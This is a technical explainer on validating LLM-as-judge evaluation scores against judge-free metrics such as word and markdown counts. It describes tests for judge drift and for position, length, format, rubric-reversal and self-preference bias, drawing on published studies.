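# Cross-checking LLM-as-judge scores with judge-free behavioral metrics

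## What judge scores and judge-free metrics each measure

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a text or to choose the better of two texts. Companies and researchers use judges to grade the output of other language models because an essay, summary or customer reply rarely has one right answer that a program could check for, and human graders are slow and expensive. The practice spread quickly after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

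But the judge is a language model too, and its scores can change even when the texts don't. A team that tracks only the score can't tell when this has happened. One safeguard is to compare the score with a judge-free metric, which is a number that a fixed procedure computes from a text without using any language model's judgment. The simplest such metric is length. Both the score and the metric describe the outputs of the evaluated model, meaning the model or product being measured.

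### From prompt to score

To grade a single answer, Zheng and colleagues prompt a model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The user's question and the answer follow these instructions. The judge must write a short explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format.

The format matters because the judge returns text, and a program (the parser) has to find the rating in it. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), where 17 models rated news summaries from 1 to 5, the parser takes the first valid whole number in the reply. If it finds none, the software asks the judge once more and allows a longer reply. Parsing can fail often. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) could not extract a verdict from about 24% of the replies of one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and switched to an interface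 that forces the model to fill in a verdict field.

In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one text at a time, on whatever scale the evaluator chooses. In one prompt from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge must give a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives one question with two answers and replies A, B or tie. The results are usually summarized as a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins. Either format can include a reference answer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. On a small set of math questions, Zheng and colleagues found that a reference answer cut GPT-4's grading failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

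Pairwise comparison can pick up subtle differences between two answers that pointwise scores may miss, as Zheng and colleagues pointed out, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, and ten models make 45 pairs. Pointwise scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. On one benchmark that Ayyagari used, the scores Gemini 2.5 Pro gave averaged 9.58 out of 10, which leaves little room to tell good answers apart.

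Pointwise and pairwise scoring also have different weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped when they added distracting features that judges like, compared with 9% of absolute scores. A team that tracks a product over months with pointwise scores is therefore more exposed to changes in the judge, while surface polish is more likely to skew side-by-side comparisons of old and new answers.

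A score labeled "quality" is the judge's overall impression, and the written criteria may account for only part of it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) had four judges rate pairs of answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then give an overall verdict. When the overall verdicts were fitted to the judges' own ratings on the criteria, the share of variation left unexplained ranged from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. These were small or older models, and a current judge may follow its rubric more closely.

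### Three kinds of judge-free metric

A lexical metric depends on which words or word sequences occur in a text and how often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a simple example. After users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone, the company counted verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen 175% and "gremlin" 52% since the launch of GPT-5.1.

Structural metrics count features of layout or form, such as headings, list items, questions or code blocks, regardless of wording. In an early experiment, Zheng and colleagues took answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. A five-item list became a ten-item list, a change that a count of list items detects.

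An embedding metric measures the distance between vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model called an encoder produces from texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that are close together. For instance, one could average the vectors of last month's answers, do the same for this month's, and measure the distance between the two averages. The encoder is often a small language model itself, but it doesn't judge which text is better.

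Each kind has weaknesses. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes them for the common case of comparing a text with a human-written reference. Word overlap can be low between two sentences that mean the same thing, and an encoder can give similar embeddings to a sentence and its negation. Both problems remain when comparing two batches of model output.

Some tools are only partly judge-free. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a family of small scoring models that are cheaper to run than a prompted judge and steadier, because they always give the same text the same score. But they trained these models on more than half a million examples that GPT-4.1 had rated. Although no language model judges the text at scoring time, the scores can still reflect GPT-4.1's preferences, which makes them a poor independent check on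 a judge with similar preferences.

### Why the two kinds of number fail differently

A judge score, which people read as a measure of quality, depends on more than the text being judged. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) lists the other factors: the slice of the benchmark, the judge model, the prompt, the decoding settings (which govern how the model picks its words), the parser, and any rule that combines several verdicts into one. Changing any of these can change the score even if the answers stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that scores for identical research proposals shifted between neighboring versions of the same judge, in no consistent direction.

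An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison even when its version and settings stay the same. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times over the same comparisons, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero, and measured a flip rate of about 5% per verdict. The rate varied widely between judges, down to 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark. Gemini's flips mostly averaged out, so the top of the ranking was the same in every run. Flips therefore matter more for single verdicts than for averages over hundreds of prompts.

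A word count avoids these problems because the same code always returns the same count for the same text. If the count differs between two batches, the text differs. Embedding metrics are just as stable if the team keeps its own copy of the encoder. An encoder accessed through a provider's interface can change, as a judge can.

A judge-free metric shows that outputs differ but seldom shows whether they are better. For example, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's output rose 175%, but someone still has to decide whether that is a fault. OpenAI conceded that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and no drop in evaluation scores had flagged the habit.

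Word overlap with a reference solution can correlate with human grades. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, has a reference solution for each problem. Across 45 solutions, word overlap with the reference, as measured by the standard formula BLEU, correlated with human grades at 0.70, while embedding similarity correlated at only 0.32. However, the human graders used a rubric built on the same reference, so some correlation was bound to appear, and most open-ended tasks have no reference solution.

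### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Since the judge is the only one of the two instruments that offers a verdict on quality, someone has to check its verdicts against people's. The obvious figure is the percentage of cases on which they agree. That figure flatters the judge, because two raters who never read a word would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

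κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions.

Suppose a person and a judge each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or not. Both accept 72 and both reject 12, so they agree on 84. They disagree on the other 16, each accepting eight that the other rejects, so each accepts 80 answers in total and rejects 20. Random labels in those proportions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). A judge that accepted everything would agree with this person 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

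*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports both percent agreement and kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark with expert human verdicts on pairs of answers. A judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. To explain that gap by itself, chance agreement would have to be 71%, which is implausible when the human verdicts are split fairly evenly among A, B and tie. The 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. A percentage and a kappa are comparable only when they cover the same items.

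### Bias, drift and behavioral change

Judge bias occurs when something that should not count, such as the order of two answers or the amount of formatting, systematically affects the judge's verdict. Zheng and colleagues described position bias (favoring an answer for its place in the prompt), verbosity bias (favoring longer answers) and self-enhancement bias. This last bias, more commonly called self-preference, is a judge's tendency to rate output from itself or its model family higher than the quality warrants.

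Judge drift is a change over time in how a judge scores the same texts. A judge can be badly biased without drifting. For example, one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun but clearly favored one answer position.

Behavioral change is a change, for better or worse, in the distribution of the evaluated model's outputs on the same inputs. A model often answers the same question differently on two occasions, so the evidence for change is a shift across many answers, not a difference between two.

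A team can separate judge drift from behavioral change by re-scoring an anchor set, a fixed set of texts that usually have human labels. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) sets such texts aside before monitoring begins and mixes them into the stream that the current judge scores. Changes in the evaluated model can't affect these texts, so only a change in the judge can shift their scores systematically. Li combines an alarm on the live scores with an alarm on the anchors to reach one of three verdicts: no drift, system drift, or judge drift. When both alarms go off close together, the verdict is judge drift, because a changed judge makes the live alarm untrustworthy.

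### Four possible results

Anchors reveal changes in the judge, while judge-free metrics reveal changes in the outputs. Suppose a team collects answers to the same 500 prompts in March and June, has the judge score each batch as it arrives, and computes the same metrics on both. The team can then check whether the judge scores and each metric changed by more than their usual noise.

| Judge score | Judge-free metrics | What might have happened |
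|---|---|---|
| Moves | Move | Behavior changed and quality changed with it. Or behavior changed only on the surface, and judge bias turned that into a different score. Or the judge drifted while behavior was changing. |
| Stays | Stay | Nothing changed. Or something changed that neither signal registers. |
| Moves | Stay | The judge drifted, or someone altered its prompt or parser. Or quality changed in a way that the metrics do not register. |
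| Stays | Move | Behavior changed with no effect on quality. Or quality changed and the judge failed to register it. Or judge drift cancelled out a real change. |

When a judge score and a judge-free metric move together, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because padding can raise both. In a 2023 experiment with padded lists, the padding doubled the item count, and two of the three judges usually preferred the padded answer.

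A real failure can leave both the judge score and the judge-free metrics unchanged. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 pairs of assistant replies in which one reply used the user's history properly and the other did not. The two replies are comparable in completeness, specificity and style, so counts of words or headings would show little difference between them. The judges also missed many of the errors. On the sample given to both people and judges, when a reply neglected a preference that still applied, people recognized the error 94.4% of the time and the best judge 63.9%. When a judge does catch such an error, its score may correctly change while the judge-free metrics stay the same.

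A score can also stay the same because the judge has stopped distinguishing between outputs. Zhang and Yang tested one new version of Mistral Small as a judge, and it gave 93% of their proposals the same score. An average of such scores would barely change even if behavior changed a lot. Zhang and Yang used a lexical metric to check whether the judge was still responding to the proposals at all. For pairs of its written justifications, they divided the number of three-word sequences found in both by the number found in either. The average was 0.047, so the judge was writing a different justification for each proposal while giving nearly all of them the same score.

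## Testing the judge for length, format and position bias

When a judge's scores rise along with word count, the answers may have improved, or the judge may favor long answers. A team can test for bias by giving the judge pairs of answers that differ in one known respect but match in everything that should affect the score. If the judge consistently prefers one kind of answer in these pairs, it is biased. Most of these tests need no human labels, because the person who builds a pair already knows the fair verdict.

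### Scoring a test

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 375 controlled pairs and ran them through five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Of these pairs, 150 concern self-preference, which the next section covers. The other 225 test for position, length and format bias, and on most of them the fair verdict is a tie. For each bias, Soumik names a target, such as the longer answer, and computes a signed bias score:

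b = P(prefers target) − P(prefers other)

Ties count toward the total number of pairs but not toward either side. Suppose a judge sees 50 pairs, prefers the longer answer in 30, prefers the shorter in 10 and calls the other 10 ties. The score is then b = 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40. It runs from −1 to +1, and a negative value means the judge favors the shorter answer.

A score of zero can mean that the judge called every pair a tie, or that it picked each side equally often, perhaps by guessing. Reporting the share of ties next to b helps tell these cases apart. Scores from small sets are also imprecise. In the example above, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.22.

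A judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same prompt. To account for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send every original prompt twice. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change when they alter the pair. If 12% of verdicts change after an alteration and 5% change on repetition, the excess is 7 percentage points. They call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess is above 5 points.

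### Swapping the order

Testing for position bias means showing the judge the same two answers in both orders, in separate requests, and translating each verdict from a slot back to an answer. A fair judge picks the same answer both times. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks different answers. The signed score, with the first slot as target, shows whether the flips favor one slot. A judge that flips at random has a high flip rate and a signed score near zero.

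Soumik used a quicker version, with the same text in both slots. None of the five judges had a position score larger than 0.04.

Norman and colleagues tested position bias on real pairs of different answers. Their study covers 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and about 541,000 judgments. They measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the distance was 0.125, so one slot won about 62% of the time and the other 38%, which would be a lean of 0.25 on Soumik's scale. The results probably conflict because a judge can easily recognize two identical texts and call a tie, while a lean toward one slot is more likely to show when the answers differ and the choice is hard. Norman and colleagues also switched off Flash's reasoning, which may have increased its lean. Either way, a team should test by swapping the order of real answers and not rely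 on identical ones.

A rerun would not expose the bias of the two judges mentioned earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small open model called Qwen 3 8B. On a scale where 1 is perfect repeatability, Gemini scored 0.988 and Qwen scored 0.992. Qwen also had the largest position bias of all the judges, at 0.192.

A judge's agreement with people doesn't show whether it has position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both matched about 83% of the human verdicts on MT-Bench, although Pro had almost no position bias (0.002). Across the 21 judges, this percentage was 34 to 41 points higher than Cohen's kappa, partly because it leaves out the pairs that people called a tie. When Soumik included those pairs, Pro agreed with people on only 66%, with a kappa of 0.455. Norman and colleagues report nearly the same kappa for Pro, 0.447. Leaving out ties therefore seems to account for about 17 of the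 38 points between Pro's percentage agreement and its kappa.

Newer judges do better on some tasks. Lukassen and colleagues found that five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly change their verdicts when the two answers are swapped. But *LLMAdBench* (2026), in which eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertising, reports that verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for the best judge. A judge's position bias can also vary by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small position bias on MT-Bench (0.041), but *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 comparisons of summaries in which Haiku's verdicts on the two orders conflicted. Haiku chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. A team therefore has to run the swap test on the kind of text it plans to evaluate.

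The judge-free check for position bias is the share of comparisons in which each model's answer came first, taken from the evaluation log. Word and heading counts can't reveal this bias because order isn't a property of the text. If the new version's answer always came second, a judge that favors the second answer, like Haiku, would raise its win rate regardless of quality. Running every pair in both orders fixes the share at one half, so the judge's preference averages out.

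Many teams go further and record a tie whenever the two orders disagree. When one answer really is better, this lowers the judge's accuracy, because a verdict that was right in one order becomes a tie. On LLMBar, a benchmark of such pairs, Soumik found that the rule cut GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels by 11 points.

### Padding and truncating

The padding test compares an answer with a longer version that adds no information. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers, from an average of 64 words to 178. In 16 of the pairs, the expanded version was shorter than the original, so it is important to score each verdict by actual word count. Soumik's first analysis did not do this, and one list of claims in the paper still has all five judges favoring the shorter answer. The corrected values, given below, show three judges favoring the longer one.

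A program can also add the padding. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) appends repeated sentences to a good answer, which makes it longer and plainly worse. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, chose the padded version 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. These rates are rough, with only 40 judgments per language, but they suggest testing each language separately.

The truncation test checks whether a judge that penalizes padding also penalizes length in general. Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary. The original answer is more complete than the shortened one, so a fair judge should choose it.

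For each judge, the table shows Soumik's results with a basic prompt and the length correlation that Norman and colleagues calculated on natural pairs (answers that different models wrote to the same question).

| Judge | Padding: bias toward longer | Truncation: share correct | Format: bias toward markdown | Length correlation, natural pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
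| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

Llama and the two Gemini models favored padded answers, but all five judges nearly always recognized the complete answer. Claude's −0.12, which Soumik interprets as a preference for concise answers, is a margin of six pairs in 50. Chance could easily produce that margin unless Claude called nearly all the other pairs ties.

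These scores depend on both the judge and its prompt. When Soumik asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o's length bias went from −0.04 to +0.26. A team that edits the judge's prompt should rerun the tests.

Judges can also penalize longer answers, especially outside pairwise comparison. For a judge that scores one answer at a time, the test is to score the original and the padded version separately and average the difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did something similar with translations in *Penalizing Length*. They joined consecutive error-free passages from the same document and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the result. Going from one passage to five lowered the score by 1.8 to 8.5 points out of 100, depending on the language.

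Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar penalty in several recent reward models, which are trained to give a text a numerical score. The penalty made these models more likely to rank a wrong answer to a math problem above a wordy correct one. The models' developers had trained them on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

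Judges can be biased for or against padding, so Lukassen and colleagues pad the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another. A judge that rewards padding makes more mistakes when the worse answer is padded, and a judge that punishes padding makes more when the better answer is padded.

Word count is the judge-free metric for detecting the influence of length. If a new model version wins mainly on prompts where its answers are longer, and the judge has failed the padding test, the team should doubt the gain. Regression can then estimate how much of the gain remains at equal length, as a later section explains. The share of word sequences that occur more than once is a useful second metric for detecting repetitive padding.

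### Why natural pairs show almost no length bias

The last column of the table seems to contradict the first. Norman and colleagues took natural pairs of answers from MT-Bench and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They concluded that length bias has become much less of a practical concern since 2023, but warned that they had used only one prompt and one measure of the bias.

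The two studies used different prompts, which may explain some of the conflict, but they also measured different things. One measured the effect of making an answer longer while changing little else. The other measured whether longer answers win more often in natural pairs, so its result also reflects other differences between the answers, including quality.

A biased judge can produce a correlation of about zero. Suppose 60 of 100 natural pairs have a clearly better answer, the shorter one in 40 pairs and the longer one in 20, and the judge gets all of these right. In the other 40 pairs the answers are equally good, and the judge picks the longer one 30 times and the shorter one 10 times. Longer answers then win 50 of the 100 comparisons, so length appears to have no effect, but the bias score on the equal pairs is +0.50.

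Natural pairs can also make a fair judge look biased. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 127,000 human votes from a French chatbot comparison site. Longer answers won more often, even after the analysis controlled for model, formatting and vocabulary. The researchers decline to call this a bias, since a longer answer may be more complete. A judge that agreed with these voters would favor longer answers for the same reason. *RATE* (2024), which compares natural texts with controlled rewrites, suggests that much of the apparent length bias in reward models comes from naively comparing natural texts.

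The correlations that Norman and colleagues report are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, a correlation whose true value is zero would typically be off by about 0.02 by chance, yet all 21 judges' correlations were closer to zero than that. This could still occur by chance, because the judges saw the same pairs and mostly agreed, so their errors would be similar. Still, anyone who repeats the calculation over both answer orders should check that the length difference changes sign when the answers swap places. If it doesn't, a real preference for length will cancel out.

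In controlled expansion, the model that writes the padding may add a helpful example or a clearer explanation, and a fair judge could then prefer the longer version. Soumik had people check the format pairs but reports no such check of the expansions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a suitable check, in which three graduate students rated each of 250 padded answers against its original. A rewriting model may also change more than it was asked to, for instance by fixing typos. *RATE* addresses this by rewriting the text twice, so that both versions in the comparison have been through the rewriter.

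An expansion test also can't show how much length matters in practice. Soumik's longer answers were nearly three times the length of the originals, while two versions of a product may differ by 10%. His originals were also short, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that on three of six datasets, four strong judges generally became less accurate as outputs got longer. A safer test pads real outputs from the product by about as much as their length has changed between versions.

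A team with human labels can also learn more from natural pairs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A large positive difference means the judge makes more mistakes when the better answer is shorter. Unlike the plain correlation, this measure separates bias from a link between length and quality.

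For a team whose product has become wordier, the padding test comes closest to measuring whether extra words alone would have raised the score. A near-zero correlation between length and score over natural pairs does not rule out length bias in the judge.

### Markdown against plain prose

To test for format bias, the judge can be shown the same content with markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold text) and as plain paragraphs, in both orders. Soumik's first 50 pairs all had the markdown version first, so a preference for markdown could not be distinguished from a preference for the first position. To correct this, he added 50 pairs in the reverse order and averaged the results.

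Format bias ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was the largest of the three biases for every judge except Llama, whose length bias was slightly larger. Averaging scores across these judges would not cancel the format bias, because it has the same sign for all of them.

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it may be partly legitimate. To check, Soumik and one volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate. Because the sample is very small, the margin of error on the human figure is at least 13 points. The two people also agreed on only 53% of the pairs. A judge that picks markdown 97% of the time clearly has a stronger preference for it than these two people, but a judge at 73% might not.

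The preference for markdown also depends on the subject. On math questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude's score was zero and Gemini's was +0.25. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may really help with technical answers. But markdown doesn't help in an app that shows the raw symbols.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests format bias with 500 pairs of math answers. In each pair, the incorrect answer has typeset equations and step headings, and the correct one is plain text. A judge that picks the formatted answer has therefore made an error, even if readers prefer the formatting. This test is better for finding out whether formatting can hide mistakes, while Soumik's is better for testing judges on answers of similar quality.

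Counts of headings, list items and bold phrases show whether formatting could be affecting a live score. If these counts jump in the same week as the win rate and the judge has a strong format bias, the team can strip the markup from both sets of answers and have the judge compare them again.

### Reversing the rubric

The tests so far change the answers. Another test keeps the answer fixed and reverses the rubric, the written criterion that the judge applies. If an answer meets the criterion "recommends seeing a doctor", it should fail the criterion "does not recommend seeing a doctor". A judge that gives the same verdict both times may not be using the criterion.

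*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. Qwen2.5-7B judged answers from two other small models. After the reversal, its verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of the other's.

The judge seems to fail answers by default, which is a simpler fault than ignoring the rubric. In nearly all the cases where its verdict did not change, it had marked the answer as violating both the original criterion and its reverse. It almost never marked an answer as satisfying both. Some of the double failures may be correct, if the reversed criterion was not an exact negation. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose". The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand,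 but anyone repeating the test should make sure that every answer must pass exactly one criterion in each pair.

Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer, using one text written to satisfy the criterion and one written to violate it. The verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of 493 pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%. So many changes in the wrong direction suggest noise, either in the judge or in the answers, which another small model wrote. Rerunning the judge on the same answers and counting how often its verdicts changed would have helped to separate the two.

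In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a milder test on seven mostly newer judges and included a plain rerun for comparison. They kept the criteria and reversed only the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. On summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time on the plain rerun and 80.8% after the reversal, a drop of 17 points. GPT-5.4 dropped only 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Without the rerun, the two judges would have looked about equally reliable. The judges mostly followed the reversed scale, but the drop exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, so the choice of numbers still affects scores.

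Some criteria are simple enough for a program to check, which gives a judge-free comparison. If the rubric requires a dose, a search for a number followed by "mg" finds most of the answers that state one. When the judge's verdicts on that criterion correlate only weakly with the search results, someone should read a sample of the answers before trusting the judge on criteria that no program can check.

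## Testing the judge for self-preference

A judge may rate its own answers above other models' answers because it is biased or because its answers are better, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four language models choose between definitions from English dictionaries and definitions written by the same four models, with the sources hidden. One model's preference for its own definitions reached 73 percentage points, but some of those definitions may have been better than the alternatives.

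A large gap may reflect better work rather than bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap in favor of its own work, but nearly every other judge also rated that work among the best. A judge can also be biased without showing a gap. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where models ranked answers to medical questions, a Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

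### Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge

The Qwen result comes from comparing judges on the same text, so differences in text quality can't explain it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this control matters. In its experiment, judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four. No judge saw text it had written, so the experiment tests preference for a model family.

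The first measure of self-preference was how much more support each judge gave its own family than the other families. Qwen looked strongly biased (+0.160) and Yi looked fair (−0.004), but these scores mostly reflected the quality of each family's answers (r = 0.95). The second measure was how much more support a family's answers received from that family's judge than from the other three judges. On this measure, Qwen and Yi were equally biased, at +0.076.

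Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use a panel of other models as a proxy for quality. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 vote on each pair of answers, and the majority verdict is the "gold judgment". The bias score is

DBG = (win rate the judge gives its own answers) − (win rate the gold judgments give them)

When Qwen2.5-72B's answers were compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen's win rate was 52.3% with Qwen as the judge, 50.0% with Llama as the judge, and 54.5% under the gold judgments. Qwen's DBG score is the first figure minus the last, or −2.2 points, so Qwen rated its own answers slightly lower than the gold judgments did. Comparing only the two models' judgments would have made Qwen seem to favor itself.

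The panel is an imperfect proxy. On 100 pairs, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time (a kappa of about 0.43). If the panel and the judge share a preference, for example for markdown, the subtraction also hides it.

Guessing can also look like bias in the DBG score. A judge that guesses gives every model a win rate near 50%. If its own answers deserve to win 10% of the time, its DBG score is about +40 points even if it has no preference for its own text. Chen, Wang and colleagues report a score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, both paired with Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that larger judges are less biased, but guessing could explain most of the difference.

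### Using questions with a right answer

On math, factual and coding questions, a program can check which answer is correct, so no panel is necessary. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. To separate merit from bias, they looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Most of Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, was legitimate, because when it chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

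The harmful self-preference propensity is how often a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is the wrong one. For Qwen2.5-72B it was 86% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but on these two benchmarks they were more likely to prefer the mistakes they did make.

Even an 86% propensity doesn't prove that authorship matters. A judge that got a problem wrong the first time will often get it wrong again while judging. If it calculates 12 where the correct answer is 15, it may choose any response that gives 12, regardless of which model wrote it.

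### Swapping in another model's mistake

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. The correct or better answer on the other side stays the same. For each question they calculate

Δ = P(judge chooses its own losing answer) − P(judge chooses another model's losing answer)

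If the judge simply finds the question hard, the two probabilities should be about equal. Only a positive average Δ counts as self-preference. The researchers applied the control to 37,448 pairs from four earlier studies. The table shows some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

| Judge and benchmark | Chooses own losing answer | Chooses another model's losing answer | Δ (points) |
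|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The tiny Qwen model was guessing. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but was just as likely to choose another model's wrong answers. GPT-4 was much less likely to favor its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

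On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Individual judges can still have large biases despite this average. On MATH500, the average reduction was about 99%, but some judges' self-preference fell below zero, which offset what remained in others. Qwen2.5-72B still showed 20 points of self-preference there, although on only 20 questions. On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges, including all five Qwen models, still significantly preferred their own wrong answers.

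The 89.6% is also not a share of errors that disappear. The judge still gives credit to wrong answers, but because of its poor grasp of the question, not because of who wrote them. Such errors can benefit both models in a comparison, but when a single model is tracked over time, they inflate its score wherever it makes the same mistakes as the judge.

The control assumes that the two losing answers are equally bad. A strong judge's wrong answer may be better argued than a weaker model's, which would produce a positive Δ without any bias. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only models of similar ability, and again using only answers with the same mistake. The results were consistent but less precise. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was inferior, so the control still has the weakness of gold judgments there.

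### Measuring without human labels

Many evaluation tasks have neither a right answer nor a budget for human labels. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) test for self-preference in such cases by finding pairs of equally good answers, where a fair judge should have no reason to favor its own. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models to 100 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. They counted two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, with each pair shown in both orders.

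The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline from pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a score of +0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a score of −0.229. Eight models significantly favored their own answers, and nine significantly favored other models' answers.

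The baseline corrects for verdicts that flip with position, but not for general preferences such as favoring long answers, which Yang, Hu and colleagues intend it to remove. To compute it, they name one answer in each outside pair as the target and count how often the judge chooses it in both orders. Since each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the target, a perfectly consistent judge would choose the target about 50% of the time, whatever its preferences. LongCat may therefore choose its own answers because of a style it would also favor in other models' answers. Having other judges compare the same pairs would show whether they also prefer LongCat's answers.

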